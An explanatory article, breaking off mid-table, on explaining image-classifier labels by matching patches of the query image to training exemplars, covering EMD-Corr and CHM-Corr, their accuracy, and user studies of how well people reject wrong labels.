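# Explaining image classifications by matching patches of the input to patches of example images

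## What is a patch-level correspondence explanation?

A patch-level correspondence explanation is a way to justify the label an image classifier gives a picture. The user sees several training images from the class the classifier chose, with coloured boxes that pair small regions of the picture with small regions of each training image. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to help people check a machine-learning system's output. It is an example-based method because it justifies a decision using known cases.

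*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) illustrates the idea with a photograph of an ibex, a wild mountain goat, against a cloudy blue sky. One classifier labels the photograph "parachute" because training photographs of parachutes also show clouds in a blue sky. Another classifier, which compares the photograph with training photographs region by region, labels it "ibex". The photograph to be labelled is called the query image, and the labelled training images that the user sees as evidence are called exemplars.

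Both classifiers rely on a neural network called ResNet-50, which turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers by which similar content gets similar lists. If f(Q) is the embedding of the query image and f(G) that of a training image, each 2,048 numbers long, the distance between the two images is

D(Q, G) = 1 − f(Q) · f(G) / (‖f(Q)‖ ‖f(G)‖)

This distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases. A nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) computes it for every training image, takes the k closest images (20 in the 2022 study) and gives the query image the most common label among them, which for the ibex was "parachute".

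The mistake comes from averaging over the whole image. ResNet-50 first produces a separate list of numbers for each of the image's 49 patches, which form a 7 by 7 grid, and kNN uses the average of these lists. When a small animal appears against a large sky, most of the patches that go into the average show sky. A patch-matching classifier keeps the lists separate. It pairs patches in the query image with patches in a training image that it judges to match, and each pair is called a correspondence. It then uses five correspondences to score how well the training image fits, so it can leave the sky out of the comparison.

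Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers of this kind, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which use different algorithms to pair patches. Both labelled the ibex correctly, and CHM-Corr did so mostly from the animal's features. The method does not guarantee that the five patches fall on the animal, and in some of the bird photographs they fell on the background.

### What the user sees and has to decide

The screen shows the query image, the classifier's label, a confidence score and up to five exemplars from the predicted class. Coloured boxes mark five patches in each exemplar, and boxes of the same colours mark the matching patches in the query image. On the code page for their 2022 paper, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tell readers to compare boxes of the same colour, face with face and neck with neck. They chose five pairs after preliminary trials in which nine or more made the picture too dense to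 read and three gave users too little information.

The patch-matching classifiers' confidence score is the percentage of the 20 highest-ranking training images that belong to the chosen class. If two of the 20 do, the user sees a score of 10%.

A Yes-or-No question appears below all this. In one sample screen, the classifier has labelled a bird as a junco, a small North American sparrow, and the question is "Is this junco?" In this accept-or-reject task, the user judges the classifier's label and never has to name the bird. A preceding screen introduces the class with a few training images so that people who have never heard of a junco can take part.

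The marked patches are directly linked to the label because the boxes show all five pairs that went into an exemplar's score. Many other explanations are post hoc: a separate procedure produces them after the classifier has assigned a label, and they may misrepresent how it did so. Even an accurate display of the comparison may not help anyone, though, and only tests with people can show whether it does.

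### Why wrong labels are the hard part

A user can fail at the task by rejecting a correct label or by accepting a wrong one. Accepting a wrong label is called over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. In a test where half of the labels are right, a person who accepts every label scores 50% but misses every error. This over-reliance is visible only when accuracy is calculated separately for right and wrong labels.

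This format makes errors hard to catch. The exemplars always come from the class that the classifier chose, so when the label is wrong, the user sees pictures of the wrong class that closely resemble the query image. A lay person who sees one flycatcher beside five similar flycatchers of another species has little reason to doubt the label. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that plain nearest-neighbour explanations mislead people in this way.

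In recent studies, people shown such explanations were much better at recognising right labels than wrong ones. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a later relative of the format, which uses matched points instead of boxes. Its 51 participants knew a fair amount about AI and little about birds. With matched points, they recognised 88% of the right labels and 35% of the wrong ones, compared with 86% and 36% for a heatmap method and 78% and 46% for a method with boxes. Each figure rests on fewer than 80 judgements, so the order of the three methods is uncertain, but with all three, participants caught fewer errors than the 50% expected from random guessing. *EPIC* (2025), which explains labels on ImageNet and on bird photographs through patches of typical images, reports the same difficulty with wrong labels.

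The problem extends beyond photographs. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people abstract visual puzzles, and 80 of them also saw the answer of an AI that was right 60% of the time. People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or a set of probabilities did not significantly improve on showing the answer alone. People who saw written explanations agreed with 84% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Correcting an answer is a stricter test than saying No, because they had to find the right solution themselves.

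In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as their reliance on right ones. An explanation that only makes a label more convincing will have this effect, so anyone proposing a new format has to show that it does more than that.

### Heatmaps compared with nearest images

Marked patches were meant to fix problems with two older formats. One is the heatmap, which colours the pixels of the query image that counted most towards the label. It shows the user where the evidence is but gives nothing to compare it with. A heatmap over a bird's body looks much the same whether the label names the right species or a similar one. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which sorts heatmaps (also called saliency maps) by the question each one answers, points out that people may be asking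 a contrastive question, such as "Why Husky and not other Dogs?"

A whole example image offers a comparison but does not show which part of the picture mattered. Nguyen and colleagues give this as a reason for adding the boxes.

Two of the three authors had already compared the older formats directly in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). The study had 320 lay users, recruited online. Of these, 161 worked on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and 159 worked on photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each user used only one format and answered 30 scored questions about whether to accept or reject a label from ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Between 30 and 35 people used each format on each task.

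One group saw only the label and the confidence score. A second group also saw a heatmap from GradCAM, which uses the classifier's internal gradients, and a third also saw one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the classifier's score for the chosen class. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class nearest to the query image, without any marks.

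The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "all images" columns include photographs that the researchers subtly altered to fool the classifier, and the other columns cover only unaltered photographs.

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, right labels | ImageNet, wrong labels | Dogs, all images | Dogs, right labels | Dogs, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
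| Nothing more | 72.4 | 85.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 89.1 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.1 | 83.8 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Three nearest images | 76.1 | 89.3 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, the nearest images helped people most. Their advantage over GradCAM and the salient-object heatmap was statistically significant, but the paper reports no significant advantage over the confidence score alone. The heatmaps made little difference, and the salient-object heatmap, which ignores the classifier, helped people about as much as GradCAM.

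Users who saw the nearest images scored significantly worse on dogs than users with no explanation, and they caught only a third of the wrong labels. The nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as malamutes for an Eskimo dog, and lay users could not tell the two apart. The salient-object group caught the most errors on this task, apparently because its poor heatmaps made people distrust the labels in general. It also accepted the fewest correct labels.

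These scores should be compared with a baseline of about 67% rather than 50%, because two thirds of the images carried a wrong label and a user could have scored about 67% by answering No every time. No group reached 67% on dogs. The ranking of the groups also depends on the mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the answers for unaltered dog photographs to match how often the classifier errs in practice. This raised the nearest-image group's score from about 57% to 82.9%, above every other group and the classifier's own 81.1%. The reweighting favors people who tend to accept the classifier's labels, since most labels are right in practice.

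A smaller ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers showed the same pattern as the results from lay participants on that dataset. The six researchers who used nearest images averaged 76.7% and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.0%, but groups this small can support only a weak conclusion.

ResNet-34 labelled about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly, well below current classifiers. Newer methods, such as that of Wickstrøm and colleagues, use vision transformers, a later type of network, to match parts of images without extra training. Their participants still caught few of the wrong labels, which suggests that better networks have not made these errors easy for people to spot.

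### Matched patches or more pictures

The 2021 paper closed by suggesting that combining heatmaps and examples might be worth trying. Marked patches do this, but any improvement is hard to attribute because a patch-matching classifier both draws boxes on the examples and selects different examples from those kNN would show.

The example images alone can affect people's answers. In the 2021 study, every group, including the one without an explanation, saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The nearest-image group therefore differed by seeing three more images, chosen for their similarity to the query image.

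Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, varied only the choice of example images and marked no patches. They asked 98 people to judge labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. Half of the labels were wrong. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw three images selected to be typical of the predicted class. On a five-point scale of correctness, the typical images lowered the average rating of wrong labels from 2.83 to 2.49 and barely changed the rating of correct labels, at 4.33 against 4.35.

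If people judge labels better with a patch-level correspondence explanation, the reason could be the matched patches, or it could be that they saw more or better-chosen pictures. Separating these causes requires showing two groups the same exemplars but showing the boxes to only one group. The 2022 study, with 709 users, included such groups.

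## How does a classifier find matching patches and decide by them?

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr follow the same procedure except in how they compare the query image with a single training image. Like kNN, both first compute the whole-image distance D(Q, G) from the query image to every training image. They keep the 50 closest images as a shortlist and compare the query image with each of these patch by patch. They then sort the shortlist again by a finer score based on five patch pairs, a step known as re-ranking. The query image gets the most common label among the top 20 images.

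The shortlist saves time because comparing patches takes much longer than comparing whole images, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. Nguyen and colleagues also tried shortlists of 100 and 200 images, but 50 gave the best accuracy.

The shortlist also limits how much the patches can change the decision. A class with no image among the 50 cannot win. Re-ranking removes only 30 images from the vote, so a class that fills 41 or more of the 50 places keeps at least 11 of the 20 votes, a majority, regardless of the patches. A class can fill that many places on ImageNet, which has over a thousand training images for most classes, but not on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with only about 30 training photographs per species.

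### EMD-Corr: moving weight from patch to patch

EMD-Corr is named after the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one pile of earth into another. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) describe this distance in *DeepEMD* as a transport problem. Suppliers hold stocks of goods, customers need certain amounts, and each route from a supplier to a customer has a price per unit. The task is to find the cheapest set of shipments that empties every stock and meets every need. For images, the patches of one image are the suppliers, the patches of the other are the customers, and the distance between two patch embeddings replaces the price per unit.

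Zhang and colleagues used this distance to classify images from one or a few labelled examples per class. They argued that parts carry over from one class to another better than whole objects do. Many vehicles have wheels, for instance, so a network that has learned to represent wheels can use them to classify a new kind of vehicle.

EMD-Corr first computes a distance d_ij between the embedding of each patch i of the query image and that of each patch j of the training image. Each image has 49 patches, so this gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 distances. The formula is the same one that kNN uses for whole images.

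Each patch then gets a weight, so that a patch of bird can count for more than a patch of sky. EMD-Corr uses cross-correlation weights, as Zhao, Rao and colleagues did in *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching* (2021). For a patch in the query image, this means taking its cosine similarity to the average embedding of the training image, replacing negative values with zero, and dividing by the total so that the 49 weights add up to 1:

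w_i = max(0, cos(q_i, ḡ)) / Σ_k max(0, cos(q_k, ḡ))

In this formula, q_i is the embedding of patch i and ḡ is the average embedding of the training image. Swapping the two images gives the weights v_j for the patches of the training image.

A patch's weight therefore depends on the training image. In the ibex photograph, a patch of sky should get little weight when the training image shows an ibex among rocks. It can get a lot when the training image shows a parachute in the sky, because the average embedding of that image describes mostly sky. Cross-correlation suppresses whatever the two images do not share, which is often but not always the background.

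The next step is to find the transport plan. The plan gives each pair of patches a flow f_ij, the amount of weight that moves between them, and the best plan minimises

Σ_i Σ_j d_ij f_ij

No flow may be negative, the flows out of query patch i must add up to w_i, and the flows into training patch j must add up to v_j. Without the last two conditions, the optimal plan would put all the weight on the most similar pair, and the rest of the image would not matter.

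EMD-Corr finds the flows with the Sinkhorn algorithm. It starts from a table that assigns larger flows to similar pairs, then alternately rescales the rows and columns 100 times to make them add up to the required weights. The result approximates the best plan and takes less time to compute than an exact solution.

Up to this point, EMD-Corr closely follows earlier work. Zhao and colleagues summed d_ij f_ij over all the pairs, whereas EMD-Corr sums it over only the five pairs with the largest flows. The training image with the lowest sum ranks first, and the coloured boxes on the user's screen show the same five pairs.

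### A worked example with two patches

Suppose that each image has only two patches, a head and a tail. The table gives the weights, the distances and the best flows.

| | Head in training image (weight 0.6) | Tail in training image (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Head in query image (weight 0.7) | distance 0.1, flow 0.6 | distance 0.8, flow 0.1 |
| Tail in query image (weight 0.3) | distance 0.7, flow 0 | distance 0.2, flow 0.3 |

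The flows follow from the conditions. If t is the flow from head to head, the flow from head to tail must be 0.7 − t, from tail to head 0.6 − t, and from tail to tail t − 0.3. Multiplying each flow by its distance and adding up gives a total cost of 0.92 − 1.2t. The cost falls as t grows, and t cannot exceed 0.6, because the head in the training image has no more weight to take. So t is 0.6 and the cost is

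0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.20

EMD-Corr keeps only the five largest flows. Keeping only the two largest here leaves 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. The missing 0.08 comes from the part of the query's head that did not fit into the other head and was paired with a tail. That pairing was the only sign that the images match poorly, and truncation removes it from both the score and the display.

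Truncation can reverse the order of two training images. Take a second training image with the same four distances but with weights of 0.45 for the head and 0.55 for the tail. The best flows are now 0.45 from head to head, 0.25 from head to tail and 0.3 from tail to tail. The full cost rises to 0.305, so this image fits worse than the first. Yet the cost of its two largest flows is only 0.045 + 0.06 = 0.105, below the first image's 0.12, so truncation ranks it first. This happens because the truncated sum, at least in the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give, is not adjusted for how much weight the kept pairs cover. With 49 patches of equal weight, five flows would cover at most about a tenth of the total.

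Using only five pairs, few enough for the user to read as boxes, seems to have little effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, EMD-Corr labelled 74.93% of images correctly with five pairs and 74.59% with all 2,401. On CUB, it labelled 84.98% correctly with five pairs and 85.42% with all pairs.

### CHM-Corr: pairing patches with a matching network

EMD-Corr does not use a patch's position. A patch from the top of one image can pair with a patch from the bottom of another if their embeddings are similar and both still have unmatched weight. CHM-Corr pairs patches using a separate network that does use position. Min and Cho (2021) designed this network in *Convolutional Hough Matching Networks* to find the point in one photograph that corresponds to a given point in another, such as the same ear on two different cats.

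The network first compares every position in one image with every position in the other. Appearance alone produces many false matches, since one patch of feathers looks much like another, so the network lets neighbouring pairs vote. If a beak in one image corresponds to a beak in the other, the eye next to the first beak should resemble whatever lies in the same direction from the second. The revised score for pairing position x with position x′ is

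c_new(x, x′) = Σ c(p, p′) · k(p − x, p′ − x′)

where p runs over positions near x, p′ runs over positions near x′, c is the similarity in appearance, and k is a weight that the network learns. After training, k was largest for neighbours that lay close to the pair and implied nearly the same shift from one image to the other.

Earlier methods of this kind pooled votes from the entire image, so a false match in the background could gain votes if it happened to imply the same shift as the true matches on the object. Min and Cho avoid this by counting votes only within a small window around each pair. The network also compares the images at three scales, so that a small bird can match a large one.

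CHM-Corr cuts the query image into the usual 49 patches and passes the centre of each to this network, which returns the matching point in the training image, giving 49 pairs. It discards pairs whose query patch has a value below 0.55 on the cross-correlation map and weights the rest equally. It then computes the cosine similarity between the ResNet-50 embeddings of the two patches in each remaining pair and averages the five highest similarities. CHM-Corr ranks the training images by this average, highest first.

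The exact threshold has little effect on accuracy. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Nguyen and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, and accuracy stayed between 73.8% and 74.5%. They also tried two other matching networks and chose this one because it was the fastest and gave the best accuracy.

In EMD-Corr, the coloured boxes mark the five pairs of patches with the most weight. These pairs are usually similar, but an imperfect match can have enough weight to be included. In CHM-Corr, the boxes mark the five most similar pairs among the patches that pass the threshold. If the query bird has a striped belly and the bird in the training image has a plain one, the belly is unlikely to be among the five. A user looking for a reason to reject the label may therefore find no box on the feature that differs.

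### How far the boxes explain the label

EMD-Corr re-ranks each training image using only the score from its five marked pairs. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it from *DeepFace-EMD* (Phan and Nguyen, 2021), which used the Earth Mover's Distance to identify people in photographs of faces. *DeepFace-EMD* re-ranked 100 shortlisted faces by a mixture of 70% patch distance and 30% whole-image distance. On ordinary photographs, the mixture was up to 98.5% accurate, compared with about 95% for patch distance alone. EMD-Corr still drops the whole-image distance, because boxes drawn on the images could not show its effect.

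The whole-image distance still determines which 50 images enter the shortlist. If the right species is missing because its photographs have a different background, the boxes don't show this. They also don't show how the classifier arrived at the five pairs. In EMD-Corr, each flow depends on the weights of all the patches, and those weights depend on the average of the other image.

The user also sees only the images that voted for the predicted label. At a confidence score of 25%, those are five of the twenty images that voted. The other fifteen, which voted for other labels, may include several photographs of the right species with equally convincing patch matches.

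The boxes are also approximate. The layers of ResNet-50 mix information from surrounding regions, so the embedding of a patch describes more than the area inside its box.

So the boxes show why these particular images rank high, but not why the classifier predicted that class rather than another, which a user needs to know when two species look alike.

### How accurate the classifiers were in 2022

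Nguyen and colleagues compared their classifiers with kNN and with an ordinary ResNet-50, whose final layer assigns the label directly. They used ImageNet, CUB, ImageNet-ReaL (which has corrected labels for the ImageNet validation images), and four sets of out-of-distribution images (images unlike those the classifier learned from). ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images, mostly artworks, and ImageNet Sketch contains about 51,000 black-and-white sketches. DAmageNet contains 50,000 photographs with small changes that make classifiers mislabel them. Adversarial Patch contains 50,000 photographs with a round sticker, covering about 5% of the image, that tends to make ResNet-50 label them "toaster".

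The table gives the percentage of correct labels. CUB has two sets of results because the embeddings come from two networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of wild plants and animals.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 83.04 | 82.05 | 82.32 | 81.97 |
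| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| CUB, ImageNet embeddings | – | 54.72 | 60.29 | 53.65 |
| CUB, iNaturalist embeddings | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

The patch-matching classifiers were 0.7 to 1.7 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 1.3 to 4.8 points more accurate on the four out-of-distribution sets.

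Patch matching accounts for only part of that lead. On Adversarial Patch, CHM-Corr beat ResNet-50 by 4.82 points, but plain kNN beat it by 4.26, so re-ranking by patches added only about half a point. The sticker was also tailored to ResNet-50's final layer, which the other classifiers do not use. On ImageNet-R, kNN and ResNet-50 had about the same accuracy, and re-ranking added about 1.5 points. On DAmageNet, every classifier misclassified more than 90% of the images.

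In smaller tests of 5,000 images each, reported in the appendix to the 2022 paper, the patch-matching classifiers mostly lost their lead. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and settings, ResNet-50 scored 36.54%, EMD-Corr 36.56% and CHM-Corr 35.60%. On slightly blurred photographs, both patch-matching classifiers scored 65.68%, below ResNet-50's 66.12%. With slight noise, all three were within 0.2 points of one another. Differences this small could easily be due to chance with only 5,000 images. The evidence for greater robustness therefore comes mainly from artworks, sketches and deliberately altered photographs.

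On faces, the same idea had produced much larger gains. Phan and Nguyen found that re-ranking raised the accuracy of a face-recognition network called ArcFace from 87.35% to as much as 96.26% when they cropped the query photographs at random. On masked faces, re-ranking raised accuracy from 39.79% to 48.23%, while retraining the network on masked faces without re-ranking raised it only to 41.64%. On ordinary photographs, the gain was under 0.2 points. Face photographs suit the method well because software aligns them beforehand and almost every patch contains part of a face, whereas photographs of birds and household objects have no such fixed layout. A mask also spoils only some of the patches and leaves the others intact.

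On CUB, whether EMD-Corr beat kNN depended on the embeddings. It was 5.57 points more accurate with a network trained on general ImageNet photographs, but about half a point less accurate with one trained on wildlife photographs. A likely reason is that the second network's whole-image average already captured the details that distinguish species, so comparing patches added little. CHM-Corr was less accurate than kNN with either network.

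### Which patches matter

Weighting the patches affected accuracy far more than the number of pairs did. When Nguyen and colleagues gave all 49 patches in EMD-Corr the same weight, accuracy fell from 84.98% to 79.72% on CUB with the iNaturalist embeddings and from 74.93% to 74.47% on ImageNet. In both cases EMD-Corr then did worse than kNN, which does no re-ranking.

Phan and Nguyen had found the opposite on faces. For cropped queries, equal weights gave 96.26% and cross-correlation weights 91.31%. The likely reason, which they also give, is that close-up faces have almost no background to suppress. In a photograph of a small bird in a tree, by contrast, a plan with equal weights puts most of its flow on leaves.

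CHM-Corr uses cross-correlation to estimate automatically which patches matter. To test whether human annotations would work better, Nguyen and colleagues built CHM-Corr+, which uses body parts that people had marked by hand on the CUB photographs. It compares patches at up to five points, including the beak, the tail, the right wing and the right foot. It labelled 81.5% of the photographs correctly, against 83.27% for CHM-Corr. Using 10 or 15 marked points raised this only to about 82.3%.

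The comparison does not quite establish Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the five automatic patches are more important than the body parts experts would choose. CHM-Corr can use different patches for each training image, because it compares both images first and then selects the pairs that agree best. CHM-Corr+ has to use the same points each time, and it has fewer than five when a wing or foot is hidden. Background in the automatic patches may also help accuracy, since a bird on open water is unlikely to be a sparrow, but it would not help a user see which features of the bird support the label.

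### What it costs to compare patches

Nguyen and colleagues also timed each method on 1,000 query images, using a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. The times for the patch-matching classifiers cover only the re-ranking step, and the kNN time is from a fast search program that runs on an ordinary processor.

| Method | ImageNet, seconds | CUB, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 9 |
| kNN | 17 | 10 |
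| EMD-Corr, re-ranking | 2,219 | 1,928 |
| CHM-Corr, re-ranking | 10,643 | 6,921 |

On ImageNet, EMD-Corr takes about two seconds per image and CHM-Corr almost eleven. A person who checks labels one at a time could wait that long, but sorting a million photographs with CHM-Corr would take about four months on the same processor. Both methods would take far longer without a shortlist. When Phan and Nguyen ranked a whole gallery of 13,233 faces by patches, it took twelve times as long as re-ranking 100 of them, and the results were less accurate.

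### Patch matching in 2025 and 2026

These results came from older networks. Researchers have since turned to vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images for general use. Comparing their patch embeddings is enough to find corresponding parts, without a separate matching network.

*SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well embeddings can be used to match points between images. Its benchmark has 4,000 images in 100 categories of animals and objects, with more than a million pairs of matching points. By comparison, PF-PASCAL, the dataset behind the version of the matching network that CHM-Corr uses, has 1,300 image pairs in 20 categories. For each test, a program takes the embedding at a marked point in one image and finds the most similar embedding in the other image. The match counts as correct if its distance from the right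 point is within a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object.

The benchmark distinguishes finding the right kind of part, such as any wheel of a car, from finding the exact part, such as the front left wheel. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for four of the networks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an image generator, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

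| Network | Right kind of part | Exact part | Exact part, animals only | Exact part, across categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 54.9 |
| DINOv3 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 60.5 | 49.0 | 50.9 | 42.7 |
| CLIP | 25.2 | 16.2 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

DINOv2 had the best results in all four columns, although it is older than DINOv3. It still missed the exact part on about a third of the points on animals. Some of these errors would be harmless in an explanation, because a left wing can identify a species as well as a right wing. A classifier that keeps only its best few matches should also make fewer mistakes than one that has to match every point. But two boxes of the same colour may not always mark the same part of the body.

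Dünkel and colleagues gave a multiple-choice version of the task to several models that handle both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B. Each question showed a marked point in one image and four candidate points in another, and a model had to choose the right candidate in all four orderings. The best of these models scored 34.2%, compared with 81.0% for DINOv2. The models did better when a written description, such as "center point of the front left wheel", replaced the marked image, and the best score rose to 54.0%.

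Wickstrøm and colleagues built a classifier on DINOv2 that classifies images by counting matches. It uses two other models to separate the object from its background, then divides the object into 8 or 12 segments and represents each segment by the average of its embeddings. It compares these segments with those of ten typical images per class, called prototypes. Two segments match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so a segment in the query image is not matched to a prototype segment that fits another segment better. The classifier picks the class with the most matches.

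Every match counts as one vote. In the example with the head and the tail, head would match head and tail would match tail, giving two votes. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would not be used. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose equal votes so that a user only has to count matches. On CUB, a user has to inspect 2.2 images on average to follow a decision. This is closer to a complete account than seeing five of twenty voters, although the method still shortlists prototypes by whole-image similarity and depends on other models to remove the background.

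The method needs no training on birds and labels 82.2% of the CUB photographs correctly. KMEx also needs no such training, and it reaches 85.0% by comparing whole images and picking the single nearest prototype. In 2022, kNN with embeddings from ImageNet reached 54.72%, so general-purpose embeddings have improved a great deal since then. With good embeddings, comparing whole images was slightly more accurate than matching parts in both 2022 and 2025.

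Classifiers trained on CUB can do better. The highest accuracy in the comparison by Wickstrøm and colleagues is 91.6%, for ViT-NeT, which combines a vision transformer with a decision tree. The gap is far wider on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models, where ViT-NeT reaches 93.6% and counting matches reaches 44.8%. When Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with CLIP, the accuracy of their method rose to 64.0% on Stanford Cars and fell to 57.6% on CUB. CLIP was by far the weakest of the four networks in the table at matching parts, so how well a network matches parts does not by itself predict the accuracy of a classifier built on those matches.

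## Did the explanations help people reject wrong labels?

Nguyen and colleagues tested their explanations on 709 people in 2022. On bird photographs, users who saw matched patches rejected more wrong labels than users who saw plain nearest neighbours or no explanation. On photographs of everyday objects, users who saw no explanation rejected the most wrong labels. Even on birds, the advantage over no explanation is less certain than it looks from the averages, because the groups saw very different confidence scores.

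### How the study worked

Nguyen and colleagues ran the test once with ImageNet photographs and once with CUB, each time with six groups of about 60 people. For the ImageNet photographs, they took the correct answers from ImageNet-ReaL.

| Group | Source of the label | Shown with the label and confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | ResNet-50 | Nothing more |
| kNN | kNN | Up to five nearest training images |
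| EMD-Corr | EMD-Corr | Up to five re-ranked training images with marked patches |
| CHM-Corr | CHM-Corr | Up to five re-ranked training images with marked patches |
| EMD-NN | EMD-Corr | Re-ranked training images without marks |
| CHM-NN | CHM-Corr | Re-ranked training images without marks |

For each group, the researchers randomly drew 300 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and 300 that it had mislabelled. Each user judged 30 photographs, and about three users judged each photograph. On CUB, the counts in the appendix imply 15 right and 15 wrong labels per user.

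The participants were native English speakers without special training, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They earned $13.50 an hour. After five practice examples, they took a qualifying round of ten judgements for ImageNet or five for CUB, and a single mistake excluded them without pay. The researchers hand-picked clear cases for the CUB round, such as a correctly labelled painted bunting. Someone guessing had a 1 in 32 chance of passing the CUB round.

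Before every judgement, all six groups saw training images of the predicted class. Users saw three images and a one-sentence description of the class on ImageNet, and six images on CUB, so even the group with no explanation had examples to refer to. The kNN group's explanation showed at most five more images, chosen because they resembled the query image.

Nguyen and colleagues removed everyone who scored 55% or less on the test because they considered such scores close to guessing. This reduced the number of ImageNet participants from 360 to 354. For CUB, the paper gives 355 participants both before and after the removal. With group averages of 64% to 70% and standard deviations of 7 to 9 points, roughly 25 people should have been removed, so 355 is probably the number that remained.

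The exclusion rule could also hide some over-reliance. A user who accepts every label scores exactly 50%, so the rule removes the most trusting users along with the inattentive ones. If one kind of explanation led more users to accept every label than another did, the published averages would understate the difference in over-reliance.

### What happened on birds

The table gives the results for the four main groups. The "right" columns show the percentage of right labels that users accepted, and the "wrong" columns show the percentage of wrong labels that they rejected.

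| Group | CUB, overall | CUB, right | CUB, wrong | ImageNet, overall | ImageNet, right | ImageNet, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.50 | 89.78 | 41.22 | 81.56 | 92.06 | 70.28 |
| kNN | 64.75 | 96.27 | 33.22 | 75.76 | 94.53 | 56.19 |
| EMD-Corr | 67.64 | 84.94 | 50.34 | 78.87 | 93.59 | 63.14 |
| CHM-Corr | 69.72 | 85.99 | 53.45 | 77.23 | 94.65 | 59.82 |

On CUB, CHM-Corr users rejected the most wrong labels, averaging eight out of 15, compared with six for users with no explanation and five for kNN users. Both patch-matching groups also rejected more right labels. On average, CHM-Corr users rejected about two in 15 right labels, while kNN users rejected about one in 30.

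The kNN explanations seem to have made people worse at rejecting wrong labels. People who saw them caught errors eight percentage points less often than people who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the nearest images mislead people because these images resemble the query image whether or not the label is right.

Even with marked patches, users had difficulty rejecting wrong labels when two species were nearly identical. The most common error among CHM-Corr users, which Nguyen and colleagues counted 20 times, was accepting "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike. Both birds are grey with a black mask, so the boxes correctly match the mask in one photograph to the mask in the other, but they don't show users the differences they need to tell the species apart.

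According to the paper, both patch-matching groups scored significantly higher on CUB than every other group under the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of users' scores instead of their averages. A t-test calculated from the published averages and standard deviations supports this only in part. CHM-Corr's lead over the no-explanation group has a p-value of about 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance between equally good groups. EMD-Corr's lead over that group has a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for it is much weaker.

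### The groups saw different confidence scores

Users can be persuaded by a confidence score alone, without the pictures. ResNet-50's score is the probability that its final layer gives to the chosen class, whereas the other classifiers' scores are shares of 20 votes. Nguyen and colleagues displayed both as percentages, although the two kinds of score behave quite differently when the classifier is wrong.

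ResNet-50 was often wrong with high confidence. Of the 900 times that a user with no explanation judged a wrong CUB label, the screen showed a score of 75% or more 354 times. For CHM-Corr users, this happened only 53 times out of 885. The appendix breaks down the rejection of wrong CUB labels by the score on the screen:

| Group | Score below 35% | Score from 35% to 75% | Score of 75% or more | Share of wrong labels with a score of 75% or more |
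|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75.0 | 48.9 | 23.7 | 39 |
| kNN | 52.0 | 31.7 | 12.7 | 8 |
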